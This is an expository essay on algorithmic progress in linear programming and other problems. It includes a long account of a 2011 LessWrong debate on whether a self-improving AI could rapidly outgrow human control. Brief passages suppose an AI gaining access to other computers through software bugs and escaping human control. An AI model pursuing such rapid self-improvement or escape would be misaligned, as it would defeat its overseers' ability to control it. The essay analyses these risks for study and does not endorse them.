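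Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 interior-point method was practical and ran in polynomial time. Its guaranteed running time was better than the ellipsoid method's by a factor of about n^2.5, and good implementations could compete with simplex. Interior-point methods travel through the middle of the shape. They add to the objective a penalty, called a barrier, that grows without limit near the boundary, and they gradually reduce its relative weight (Song and Zhang, 2026, *A Matrix Lee–Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming*).

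For the bakery, the usual barrier uses the logarithm of the room left within each of the five limits (counting x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0). When the barrier's weight is very large, the best point is near the middle, at about (1.67, 1.64). At a weight of 10 it is (3.56, 2.85), with a profit of about 157, and at a weight of 1 it is (5.84, 2.03), with a profit of about 178. As the weight shrinks to zero, the point approaches (6, 2). The curve through all these points is the central path. A program follows it approximately by lowering the weight a little, solving a system of linear equations to find the direction back towards the path, taking a step, and repeating.

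The barrier reduces the profit by at most its weight times the number of limits, so a solver can stop once that product is small enough. With n limits, the method is proven to work when each round lowers the weight by a fraction of about 1/√n, so the number of rounds grows as √n. In practice, solvers lower the weight much faster and typically finish in a few dozen rounds, even with millions of limits.

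### How close the theory comes to a limit

In 1989, Pravin Vaidya obtained a bound of roughly n^2.5 steps for solving a program with about n variables and n constraints, and this was still the best general bound at the time of the 2011 exchange. Such a program can contain n² numbers, so reading it can take n² steps. For a million variables, Vaidya's bound is 1,000 times the reading time, ignoring constants and logarithms, and nobody had proved that any of that extra time was necessary.

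Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song narrowed it in 2018 with *Solving Linear Programs in the Current Matrix Multiplication Time*, which gives a running time of about (n^ω + n^(2.5−α/2) + n^(2+1/6)) times the logarithm of the accuracy required. Here ω is the matrix multiplication exponent, then about 2.37, and α (about 0.31) measures how thin a rectangular matrix has to be before multiplying by it takes only about n² steps. Most of the coefficients in the linear equations hardly change from one round to the next, so the algorithm keeps its earlier work and updates only the parts that have changed a lot. As a result, a round takes fewer than n² steps on average.

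With those values the first term is the largest, so solving a linear program took about as long as multiplying two matrices. *A faster algorithm for solving general LPs* reduced the last term to n^(2+1/18), in case ω ever fell close to 2. The middle term matters sooner, because with α at 0.31 it is about n^2.345, more than the n^2.25 that matrix multiplication takes according to OpenAI's 2026 paper. Song and Zhang nevertheless state that programs of this shape take matrix multiplication time, with ω at most 9/4, and cite a new paper by Song alongside the older ones. If they are right, the growth rate has fallen from n^2.5 to n^2.25 since the sceptic wrote, which is about a 30-fold saving at a million variables if constants are ignored. In practice they can't be ignored, because the fastest matrix multiplication methods have huge constants.

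The sceptic's claim holds up better for programs with many more limits than variables. In *Solving Tall Dense Linear Programs in Nearly Linear Time*, van den Brand, Lee and colleagues (2020) gave an algorithm that takes about nd + d³ steps for d variables and n limits, without using fast matrix multiplication. With 1,000 variables and a million limits, reading the input takes 10^9 steps, and the d³ term adds another 10^9. They call the running time near-optimal "barring a major advance in linear system solving", a conditional claim made nine years after the exchange.

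Most large linear programs in practice are sparse, with mostly zero coefficients, and for these the running times proved for general algorithms are far above any known lower limit. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest program that fitted on the computer in a 1999 study. It had a million rows and 1,685,236 columns but only 3,370,472 nonzero numbers, an average of two per column. Reading it takes a few million steps, whereas n^2.25 for a million variables is about 3 × 10^13. This gap has partly closed for special cases. In 2022 Li Chen, Rasmus Kyng and colleagues found an algorithm for sending goods through a network at minimum cost whose running time is almost proportional to the number of links.

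### The missing strongly polynomial algorithm

The general polynomial-time guarantees above all depend on the length of the numbers in the input. Euclid's algorithm also depends on length, since it always takes two numbers but needs more divisions when they have more digits. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations and comparisons would depend only on the number of variables and limits, and the intermediate numbers would not become unmanageably long. Elimination, the schoolbook way to solve linear equations, can meet this standard if programmed carefully.

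Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century included whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm. In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) still described this as an outstanding open question. The paper covers programs in which each limit involves at most two variables. Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1983 how to find a solution that satisfies such limits in strongly polynomial time, but a way to find the best solution in strongly polynomial time came only in 2024. The 2026 manuscript fills in two parts of the argument: how to find a starting point and how to stop the numbers from growing too long.

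The usual interior-point methods can't settle the general question. Xavier Allamigeon and colleagues constructed linear programs whose central path bends so often that any method following it in straight steps needs exponentially many of them. They proved this for the logarithmic barrier in 2018 and for every barrier of the standard type in 2022. *Interior point methods are not worse than simplex* gives an upper bound by showing that 2n simplex paths together approximate the central path well, so a suitable interior-point method is fast if those paths are short.

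*Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (February 2026), by Bento Natura, removes another possible obstacle. It studies routes whose moves follow a fixed set of directions and may cut through the interior instead of keeping to the edges. For a program with m equations in nonnegative variables, it proves that a route of at most about m² log m such moves connects any two corners. A strongly polynomial way to find such a route would answer Smale's question. But practical solvers work with numbers of fixed length, so an answer might not make them much faster.

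### The 43-million-fold speed-up

The best-known figure for progress in linear programming comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council wrote that in many areas, gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Its example, from the Berlin mathematician Martin Grötschel, was a production planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speed-up. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to hardware and 43,000 to algorithms.

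The numbers match a timing that Robert Bixby, who developed the commercial solver CPLEX, showed in talks around that time. He ran different versions of CPLEX on the same 2-gigahertz Pentium 4 computer. The 1988 version took 29.8 days to solve a planning model with 401,640 constraints and about 1.6 million variables. The 2003 version took 59 seconds, which made it about 43,500 times as fast. The 82 years is an estimate, made by multiplying the 29.8 days by roughly 1,000 to allow for the slower computers of 1988.

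In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) object that PCAST drew its conclusion from a single example, linear solvers, which may not represent algorithms in general. An earlier draft, titled *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, quotes Grötschel's comparison in full and makes the same objection.

The planning model is also unusual among linear programs. In his talks, Bixby reported average speed-ups across many models from 1988 to 2004, with a factor of 3,300 from algorithms and 1,600 from machines. The planning model had therefore gained about 13 times as much from algorithms as the average model, for which the gains from algorithms and machines differed by a factor of about two. In a published study of 1987 to 2001, summarised by Koch and colleagues, he likewise attributed a factor of about 1,000 to each. A model that would have taken a year to solve ten years earlier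 took less than 30 seconds.

Bixby had a commercial interest in the result and later co-founded the solver company Gurobi. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) warn that Gurobi's chief executive designed and analysed a similar benchmark covering 21 years and had an incentive to show large gains. They also note that a time limit probably made the older solvers look faster than they were, which would make the benchmark understate the gains. Bias seems unlikely to explain a factor of a thousand, since customers could run the old and new versions themselves.

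### After 2001

Koch and colleagues extended the comparison to the next two decades. They took three solvers from 2000 to 2003 and five from 2017 to 2020, ran them all on the same modern computer, and kept the fastest time from each group for every model. Both groups solved 56 of the 60 linear programs within a day, and on those the new solvers were about nine times faster on average. To measure the speed-up from hardware, they ran the same old solver on a Pentium III and on the modern machine, which was about 20 times faster. The combined speed-up from software and hardware was about 180-fold.

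| Period and test | Gain from algorithms | Per year | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2003, Grötschel's planning model | 43,000 | 104% | 1,000 |
| 1988–2004, Bixby's average | 3,300 | 66% | 1,600 |
| 1997–2001, CPLEX on 677 models | 2.3 | 23% | not included |
| 2001–2020, Koch and colleagues | 9 | 12% | 20 |

Even the figure of nine may overstate the gain from algorithms. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores, while most of the old code could use only one, so some of the gain comes from parallel hardware. The test also left out models that the old solvers finished in under ten seconds, and Koch and colleagues acknowledge that developers had tuned the newer solvers on well-known benchmark problems.

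However, an average over models that both groups can solve leaves out models that only later became solvable. In 2008 a workshop received the model zib03, with 29 million variables and 20 million constraints, which no solver could handle. The first solution, in 2009, took 139 days. By about 2020, solving it took 16.5 hours on a large server. Koch and colleagues attribute much of the improvement on very large models to the move from 32-bit to 64-bit computing, which let programs use more memory.

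The solvers improved mainly through better preprocessing, parallel interior-point codes and linear algebra that skips zeros more effectively. Koch and colleagues write that theoretical progress on linear programming was quite limited. This is true of the methods used in these solvers, but the asymptotic bounds fell considerably in the same period.

Progress was faster in mixed-integer programming, where some variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline assigns to a route. From 2001 to 2020, better algorithms made solvers about 50 times faster on models that the old solvers could finish in a day. The old solvers could not finish 149 of the 240 benchmark models in that time. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate of a 780,000-fold speed-up from 1991 to 2015, excluding hardware improvements. These figures are for mixed-integer programming, although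 people sometimes quote such figures as progress in linear programming. Mixed-integer problems are much harder in the worst case, and a solver can save enormous amounts of time on them by ruling out whole families of possibilities. On one model in Koch and colleagues' tests, the old software had to examine 28,354 subproblems and the new software only one.

### Linear programming on graphics processors

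According to Koch and colleagues, no leading solver in 2020 used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. GPUs work best when thousands of cores perform the same simple operation on large blocks of data. Simplex and interior-point solvers spend much of their time solving equations whose coefficients are nearly all zero, and many steps in that process depend on the results of earlier ones.

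In 2021, David Applegate and colleagues at Google published PDLP, a method that avoids solving equations. It keeps a quantity for each variable and a price for each limit, and adjusts them in turn. In the bakery, the prices start at zero, so both products look profitable and their quantities rise. Once the plan uses more flour than there is, the price of flour rises and each tray earns less. The quantities eventually settle at 6 and 2, and the prices of flour and oven time settle at 10 each, the multipliers that proved 180 to be the best profit. Each round consists mostly of multiplying the table of coefficients by a list of numbers, which GPUs do well. In tests on 383 programs with a one-hour limit, PDLP failed on 49, while an earlier solver that also avoided the time-consuming equations of interior-point methods failed on 227.

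That test ran on ordinary processors. Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang moved the method to GPUs in 2023, and later that year a larger group that included them solved zib03 in about 15 minutes, compared with 16.5 hours a few years earlier. That speed-up of about 65 times reflects both a new algorithm and a much more powerful chip, and methods of this kind usually give less accurate answers than interior-point solvers. PDLP may need many thousands of rounds, and the older methods are often faster on small or awkward models.

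Commercial solvers have adopted the method behind PDLP. Mayer reports in *Gurobi 14.0 Delivers Breakthrough Performance Across All Optimization Types* that the new release expands Gurobi's version of it. A 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cites Applegate's work as evidence that solvers are still improving. Developers also still compete on the older simplex and interior-point methods. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* notes that several Chinese solvers launched since 2019 have ranked near the top of Hans Mittelmann's public benchmarks for these methods.

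*Nearly-Tight Oracle Complexity of Packing and Covering Linear Programs* (2026) proves a worst-case limit for methods like PDLP, which use the coefficients only by multiplying them by lists of numbers. The limit covers programs like the bakery's, where all the coefficients are nonnegative. On some large inputs, any such method that makes no random choices needs on the order of 1/ε rounds, up to logarithmic factors, to get within a fraction ε of the best value, so ten times the accuracy takes about ten times as many rounds. The paper also gives an algorithm that nearly matches this limit. The limit doesn't apply to interior-point methods, because they solve equations, and PDLP often needs far fewer rounds on real models.

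Linear programming had a polynomial-time algorithm from 1979 and a practical one from 1984, yet software improvements alone made the average solver about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004. Much of that gain came from constant factors and from exploiting the zeros in real models. A worst-case bound for dense inputs would not have ruled out either. The slowdown after 2001 is a better argument for the sceptic, because it shows that practical gains can also shrink. At 12% a year, software takes about six years to double in speed, and the recent jump on very large models required a different kind of chip.

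## The 2011 argument that self-improving AI has little software left to improve, and the replies

The sceptic mentioned greatest common divisors and linear programming in an argument about how quickly an AI could make itself more intelligent. The argument was in the comments on XiXiDu's *What To Do* (2011), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. XiXiDu linked to a blog post of April 24, 2011, in which the mathematical physicist John Baez explained why he was working on environmental problems rather than on making advanced AI safe, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky would have preferred. XiXiDu described the arguments for AI safety work as watertight compared with the alternatives. The sceptic objected that many of these arguments relied on an AI improving itself extremely fast, which the site's readers called "foom".

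In the usual version of this scenario, an AI rewrites its own software, the new version is better at writing software, and this repeats until the AI is far more capable than any human, perhaps within hours or weeks. Making new chips requires factories and takes months, so improvement that fast would have to come mostly from software.

### The sceptic's argument

He made his case over several comments. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

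1. To improve rapidly on the hardware it already has, an AI must make its software much more efficient.
2. It would do this largely by speeding up the basic procedures it uses all the time, such as finding greatest common divisors, multiplying numbers, computing determinants and solving linear programs.
3. These procedures already have algorithms close to the best possible, for average inputs as well as the worst ones.
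4. Many other problems it would face, such as laying out circuits and managing memory, probably have no fast general algorithm.
5. Software alone therefore can't make the AI much more efficient, and it would need better hardware too.
6. Better hardware requires factories and cooperative people, and designing it raises more hard problems.
7. Rapid self-improvement is therefore much less likely than people on the site assumed.

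He did not think it was impossible. A commenter who made the same argument under another LessWrong post called it a reason to do more research, not a decisive objection.

Of the basic procedures, determinants show most clearly that the room for improvement depends on which algorithm you start from. A determinant is a number that shows, among other things, whether a system of linear equations has exactly one solution. For an n-by-n matrix, schoolbook elimination takes about n³ steps, the best algorithm known in 2011 took slightly fewer than n^2.4, and just reading the entries takes n². The sceptic saw little room between 2.4 and 2. For a matrix with 10,000 rows, the difference is about 40-fold if we ignore constants. But he also noted that nobody used the n^2.4 method because its constant factor was so large. He guessed that it would overtake other methods at around a billion rows, and a matrix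 that size would fill about eight million terabytes. Measured from the n³ method, the room for improvement at 10,000 rows is 10,000-fold, although nobody knew how to achieve such a speed-up.

His claim about the other problems depended on the unproved conjecture that P and NP differ, which most computer scientists believe. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If the two differ, the hardest problems in NP, known as NP-complete, have no polynomial-time algorithm. One of them is deciding whether a given number of colours is enough to colour the points of a graph so that no two linked points match. A compiler meets this problem when it assigns a program's variables to a processor's few fast storage slots, since two variables in use at the same time can't share a slot. The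 sceptic also cited the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a more specific limit on colouring and on finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities (the travelling salesman problem). One of OpenAI's models disproved that hypothesis in October 2026.

The first commenter replied that an approximate answer is often good enough, or even one that merely improves on people's intuitive guesses. The sceptic answered that approximation also has limits. Suppose a city wants to build as few fire stations as possible while keeping every street close to one. An obvious method repeatedly picks the site that serves the most streets not yet covered. With a million streets, it might in the worst case pick up to about 14 times as many sites as necessary, and if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a much smaller multiple. Many such methods date from the 1970s, which suggested to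 him that researchers quickly get close to the best possible approximation.

### What he conceded

The sceptic listed several ways his own argument could fail. An AI would only need to solve real cases, which tend to have regularities that make them easier than arbitrary ones. Random cases of many NP-complete problems are also easy. An AI might gain access to other computers by exploiting programming mistakes, without solving any hard problem. No known encryption system relied on an NP-complete problem, so all of them could be breakable even if P and NP differ. He considered quantum computers the most serious exception, because nobody had proved how limited they are, and he thought it would be a bad idea to run a self-improving AI on one.

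He also accepted that an algorithm could be practical without running in polynomial time, if its running time grew slowly enough. An algorithm that takes 1.0001^n steps for n variables is exponential, but with 200,000 variables it would take about 500 million steps, which an ordinary processor could do in less than a second. Neither a proof that P and NP differ nor the Exponential Time Hypothesis would rule out such an algorithm.

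The concession about real cases turned out to matter a great deal. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a later essay on such arguments, Gwern notes that researchers have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 cities, for which the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. By 2007, they had also found a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest. Protein folding, which the sceptic gave as an example of a hard problem that an AI might need to solve, has also proved easier in real cases than in the worst case. Most mathematical models of it are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP. But natural proteins fold by themselves, so they are hardly worst cases, and Google DeepMind has released AlphaFold 2's predicted structures for about 200 million of them.

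Complexity theory still helps show which problems are difficult. Sorting takes n log n steps and is easy in practice, while simulating large quantum systems exactly is as hard in practice as the theory suggests. But the theory is a poor guide to how well a program can do on the particular cases that people, or AI systems, care about.

### Near-optimal procedures and slow programs

Even if the algorithms for greatest common divisors, multiplication and the rest were close to their limits, that would leave AI software little room to improve only if they also took up most of its running time, which the sceptic never argued.

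If a program spends 5% of its time on procedures that can't be improved, and everything else becomes instantaneous, the program runs 20 times faster. The fixed procedures would have to take half the time to limit the speed-up to a factor of two. This rule, Amdahl's law, can also weaken the case for rapid self-improvement, because even a brilliant new algorithm for a task that takes 5% of the time makes the whole program only about 5% faster.

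Even a procedure that takes nearly all the running time does not firmly limit the speed-up, because a better program may use it less often, just as Karatsuba's method uses fewer digit multiplications. To rule out large gains, the sceptic would have needed a lower bound for the AI's whole task, and nobody can define a task like "do AI research" precisely enough to prove one.

His examples also differ in how much they matter to AI. Today's systems spend most of their arithmetic multiplying matrices, and rarely need a greatest common divisor or a linear program. Determinants were a much better example than the two he mentioned first, because they are about as hard to compute as matrix products.

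### Whether there was room, and how quickly an AI could use it

One critic in the thread argued that, over five decades, people had made many intractable problems tractable and sped up others by orders of magnitude, often through mathematical ideas that did not depend on fast hardware. The sceptic strongly agreed, and added that P had turned out to be surprisingly large. Few people in the early 1970s, he said, would have expected it to include testing whether a number is prime. Programmers had also made some software much faster without changing how its running time grows with the size of the input.

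The critic then pointed to everything that humans could do in 2011 and AI could not as evidence that better software was possible, since no known lower bound was holding AI back. If enough of these abilities could be improved, an AI could gain a decisive advantage even if computing greatest common divisors never got any faster. The sceptic accepted that AI could far surpass many human skills, since humans are far from optimal. People can keep track of only a limited number of relationships, for example, and they overestimate how well others understand them. But he thought that many of these skills would not help with self-improvement. An AI that recognised faces faster than people do would be "really neat", he wrote, but no closer to designing a better AI.

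They also disagreed about how much small gains matter. The critic argued that steady improvement in predicting markets leads to exponential growth in wealth, and that steady improvement in chess leaves exponentially fewer humans able to compete. The sceptic replied that the chess example is a product of the Elo rating system. He was right about the scale, because every 400 points of difference multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so equal rating gains multiply the odds by the same factor.

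Small advantages can still add up through repetition, whatever the scale. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2,882 with the 3,358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. The difference gives Komodo an expected score of about 94% in one game. If no games are drawn, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. This is good evidence that a modest lead can decide a contest, but weaker evidence for rapid self-improvement, because winning more matches does not make a program better at chess. The market example is closer to self-improvement, since a successful trader can spend the profits on more computers.

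The sceptic agreed that there was probably a lot of room for improvement, but his main concern was speed, and this didn't show whether the improvements would take weeks or decades. The critic replied that the field of AI was about half a million hours old, and that electronic components can operate about a million times as fast as the human brain. If the pace of earlier discoveries had depended mostly on how fast researchers could think, an AI on a large computer might match the field's whole history in hours or weeks.

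That condition is demanding, because the critic's estimate requires experiments to speed up almost as much as thought. If researchers had spent just 10% of those 55 or so years waiting for experiments that can't be hurried, repeating their work would take at least five and a half years, however fast the thinking. At 1%, it would still take more than six months.

The sceptic also objected that fast thinking might find very little. After thousands of hours on factoring, an AI might have only algorithms no better than the existing ones and a very difficult proof that no better ones exist. The critic agreed that this would happen with some problems, but saw no reason to expect it for most of the problems that matter in practice. The sceptic saw reason to expect it because so many practical problems are NP-hard. By then they agreed on most of the facts and disagreed mainly about which problems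 an AI would need to solve.

### Induction and the Hutter Prize

Another commenter considered the discussion of P and NP largely irrelevant. He saw induction, the use of past observations to predict new ones, as the central problem of machine intelligence, and estimated that the brain spends about 80% of its resources on it. He argued that AI was still very far from an optimal solution, and that a machine that reached one quickly would be an enormous improvement.

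The Hutter Prize is a way to measure progress on induction. It rewards programs that losslessly compress an extract from Wikipedia into the smallest file. Compression is closely related to prediction because a good compressor gives shorter codes to more probable characters. A character assigned a probability of one half takes one bit, and one assigned a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. The commenter estimated that a perfect compressor would beat the champion at the time by about 25%.

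The 25% gap is weaker support for the sceptic than it seems, because a percentage of file size is a misleading measure. The champion reduced 100 million characters to about 16 million bytes, or 1.28 bits per character. A file 25% smaller would take 0.96 bits per character. Over a passage of 1,000 characters, the difference is 320 bits, so the better predictor would on average give the actual text about 10^96 times as much probability. We can't tell from either the 25% or the 10^96 how much more the better predictor could do. The 25% is also only a guess, since no general method can find the shortest program that reproduces a given file.

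The commenter himself warned against reading too much into it. He compared it to the board game go, where strong players thought a perfect player would be only two ranks above the best humans. The gap would probably be wider on a larger board, and he expected a harder text to leave more room for improvement too. Intelligent agents also compete with one another, so the problems they face get harder as they improve.

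The sceptic replied that good predictions are of little use if they take too long to compute. His example was a sequence defined using prime numbers and the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. With one common version of the function, the third term is 1, the remainder when the 61st prime, 283, is divided by 3. The fourth requires a prime whose position in the list of primes has far more digits than the universe has atoms. A few lines of code describe the whole sequence, but no computer could print its fourth term by the obvious method. The commenter did not dispute this, and said he had always counted sensible use of time and memory as part of good compression.

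Someone else in the thread doubted that anyone could identify the core problem of machine intelligence before building such a machine. The commenter argued that people flew paper planes long before they had a correct theory of flight, while AI researchers had a theory but not even a simple working example. The success of language models has since given the induction argument a good deal of support, because their developers start by training them to predict the next piece of text.

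### Naam's ceiling

The technology writer Ramez Naam later made a related argument in two posts that Gwern quotes at length. He argued that designing a mind twice as intelligent probably takes more than twice as much work, not that particular algorithms were near their limits. He compared this to computational chemistry, which is still difficult although a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s. Even the field's fastest and least accurate methods take time that grows with the square of the size of the system.

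If designing intelligence is like that, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The 70% figure seems to come from dividing the square root of 2, about 1.41, by 2. But on that scale the human team has an intelligence of 1, so it could have designed only an AI with an intelligence of 1, not the AI with an intelligence of 2 that Naam assumed. Gwern adds that an AI could always match itself by copying its own software.

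Naam's second post used a more consistent starting point, in which a designer of intelligence 1 can build an AI of intelligence 2. If the difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, and each generation has the same time and hardware, that AI can build one of intelligence 2.83 or so. The next generations reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches a limit of 4. Naam concluded that there is no runaway in almost any case where difficulty grows faster than intelligence.

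In this model he is right that the series levels off. But the level depends enormously on the exponent:

| Difficulty grows as intelligence to the power | Ceiling, as a multiple of the first designer |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 1.1 | 2,048 |
| 1.2 | 64 |
| 1.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.8 |

Nobody knows the exponent, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence for measuring it. Gwern objects that a ceiling would matter little if it were well above the human level. The idea of runaway machine intelligence, as I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge developed it, never required growth to continue forever. A machine would not have to approach the limits of intelligence to escape human control.

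The ceiling also depends on giving every generation the same amount of computing. If difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, doubling intelligence takes four times as much work, so an AI with a million times more computing could become a thousand times more intelligent. If difficulty doubles with each added unit of intelligence, the same increase in computing adds only about 20 units.

### Gwern's chain of premises

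Gwern treats Naam's argument as one of a family of similar arguments and lists the steps it requires. Most important tasks would have to be NP-hard or worse, and solvable only when they are small. The best agent would have to manage only slightly larger cases than its rivals, earn only slightly more by doing so, and gain little from this even in the long run. Even many such agents together would have to make little difference. The conclusion follows if every step holds, but Gwern argues that almost none does.

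Many replies to the first step are familiar, such as using randomness, accepting approximate answers and exploiting typical inputs. Gwern adds that people can change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow barcodes on the floor, and a self-driving car with poor vision can use laser sensors.

Gwern's reply about constant factors is only partly convincing. Better code and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster, and Gwern argues that this lets one agent handle much larger problems than another. If running time grows as n², a program 1,000 times faster can handle inputs about 32 times as large in the same time, but if it grows as 2^n, the faster program can handle only about ten more variables. On problems that really are exponential, the best agent would be only slightly ahead, as the 2011 argument requires.

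The replies arguing that small improvements can have large consequences are stronger. An investor who earns an extra 1% a year, or a shipping company that saves the last 1% or 2% of its costs, can beat its competitors. Similarly, a human has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 113 times as many as a cat's 760 million. Each additional neuron probably contributed less than the one before, yet humans have transformed the planet far more than cats have. This comparison shows that diminishing returns are compatible with very large effects, although it doesn't isolate the effect of neurons, since humans also have language, hands and accumulated culture.

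An AI could also change the world without being better than people at any single task, because anyone with enough hardware can copy it. Producing a human go champion requires selecting from millions of children and more than 15 years of training, while copying a champion program takes minutes.

Gwern also points out that a capable AI could obtain more computing power. This is a good answer to Naam, who assumed a fixed amount, but it leaves the 2011 argument largely intact, since the sceptic had concluded only that an AI would need to improve its hardware as well as its software. One of his critics had claimed that the world already had more hardware than people knew how to use. The sceptic replied that most of it was idle in personal computers, which an AI could not use unless something had already gone badly wrong. He gave less thought to the possibility that people would build enormous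 data centres for AI to use.

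## Measured speed-ups across many problems, 2010 to 2026

The sceptic's argument was about algorithms in general, whereas linear programming is a single problem that became a popular example partly because its solvers improved so much. Since 2013, researchers have measured progress on many other problems, from chess to the algorithms in computer science textbooks, and more recently they have timed code written by AI. The speed-ups range from none to many thousandfold. They tend to be large when the starting point was a crude method or neglected code, and small when experts had already worked hard on the method or code.

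### Six domains and a coincidence

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers SAT solving, game playing, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Its main finding was that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Grace wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as evidence on how fast an AI whose intelligence depended on algorithms might improve.

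That percentage can be read as doublings of speed. Over a period when computers became 1,000 times faster, or about ten doublings, algorithms would have added another five to ten doublings, making programs a further 32 to 1,000 times faster.

For most domains, Grace had records only of total progress, so she estimated what faster computers alone would have achieved and attributed the rest to algorithms. Chess programs, for example, gained about 50 Elo rating points a year over four decades. If doubling a computer's speed adds 50 points, and speed doubles every two years, hardware accounts for 25 points a year and software for the other 25. The actual estimates of the hardware effect were very noisy but consistent with hardware contributing about half the gain.

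| Domain | Progress | Part due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| SAT competitions, 2007–2011 | 5–15% faster a year | all, because the hardware was fixed |
| Chess | 50 Elo points a year | about half |
| Go | one rank a year | about half |
| Physics simulations | varied | about half |
| Factoring | record number grew by 5.5 digits a year | unclear |
| Mixed-integer programming | speed doubled each year | all, because the hardware was fixed |
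| Machine learning | shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | not separated |

The SAT competitions provide the best-controlled evidence in the table. Their organisers ran all the programs in a given year on the same machines, and the three competitions Grace studied produced 190,074 timings. The competitions also show some of the slowest progress, while single-processor speed was still rising by roughly 20% a year. By contrast, Grace noticed the physics simulations and mixed-integer programming because they had improved quickly. She warns that many such estimates are optimistic rather than representative, so 50 to 100% is probably too high for a typical problem.

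The economist Robin Hanson drew on a draft of Grace's report to ask on his blog, Overcoming Bias, why hardware and algorithms should improve at nearly the same rate when they are developed so differently. Hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and algorithms seemed to have improved at a rate within a factor of two of that. Huge companies develop chips through large, coordinated research programmes, while algorithms mostly come from small groups that watch and copy one another.

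Hanson considered whether digital technologies in general improve quickly, whether better software tools speed up work on both hardware and algorithms, and whether better algorithms drive chip design. He leaned towards the explanation that better hardware drives progress in algorithms. Researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas, but faster computers let them test more of them. He later added that people may already know algorithms with large overheads that become worth using only when machines are big enough.

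Hanson concluded that, if he is right, an AI confined to fixed hardware would find fewer improvements than the historical record suggests. This supports the sceptic without relying on any lower bound. He also predicted that algorithms for single processors would improve more slowly as progress in the processors themselves slowed, while parallel algorithms would keep improving.

Linear programming fits the prediction. The average yearly gain from hardware fell from about 59% in 1988–2004 to 17% in 2001–2020, and the gain from algorithms also fell. The later jump on very large models came from a method suited to graphics processors. But this is only one problem, and solver developers may have run short of good ideas at about the same time that chip designers reached physical limits.

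The coincidence may also come partly from the choice of examples. Hanson's evidence included simulations of many interacting bodies, which hardware had sped up by a factor of 10^7 over 30 years and software by a factor of 10^10. People are more likely to quote a case like that than one with no improvement.

### 113 families of algorithms

Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid this problem by taking their examples from 57 textbooks in 11 areas of computing, such as databases, robotics and cryptography. They listed the problems that the textbook authors considered important, which gave them 113 "families", each consisting of all the algorithms for one problem. They then used more than 1,137 research papers to trace when each family had improved.

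An algorithm counted as an improvement only if it gave exact answers and lowered the worst-case asymptotic running time. The size of an improvement was the old algorithm's number of steps divided by the new algorithm's at a chosen input size, ignoring constant factors.

In one of the families, the task is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum. Trying every start and end point and adding up each run takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. In 1982 Kadane found a method that goes through the list once. At each number, it either extends the best run ending just before or starts a new one, whichever gives the larger sum. For 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the best sums ending at each number are 3, −2, 4, 3 and 5, so the largest sum is 5. For a million numbers, the count falls from 10^18 steps to 10^6, a trillion-fold improvement that researchers made within five years.

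Sherry and Thompson converted each family's total improvement into an average yearly rate and compared it with the growth in processor performance from 1978 to 2017. The results depend heavily on the size of the input:

| Input size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Finding the item most similar to a given one in a collection of n items used to take about n steps and now takes about log n. This is a 15-fold improvement for 100 items and a nearly 4 million-fold improvement for 100 million. For the median algorithm family, gains from better algorithms exceed those from better hardware only at about a trillion items.

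Rates of improvement also varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large inputs. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year because researchers replaced exponential-time algorithms with polynomial-time ones. This variation weakens Hanson's puzzle somewhat, since there is no single rate of algorithmic progress to match the rate for hardware.

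Choosing the order in which to multiply a chain of matrices is one of the problems in that 14%. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) gives an example with three matrices, A (6 rows by 5 columns), B (5 by 8) and C (8 by 4). Multiplying A by B first takes 432 multiplications of single numbers in total, while multiplying B by C first takes 280. With 20 matrices there are about 1.8 billion possible orders. A program can avoid trying them all by working out the best order for every short stretch of the chain and combining those into longer ones, which takes on the order of 20³, or 8,000, steps.

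The first algorithm in a family was often brute force, which nobody would have used on a large input. A program that tried all 1.8 billion orders would be a very poor baseline. These enormous rates therefore show how much a problem can gain from better algorithm design, but they are a much weaker guide to how much faster programs ran in practice.

Progress has also slowed. In the 1970s, researchers improved about a third of the algorithm families then known, compared with 7% in the 2010s. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their limits, that the easy discoveries had already been made, or that researchers had moved on to approximate methods.

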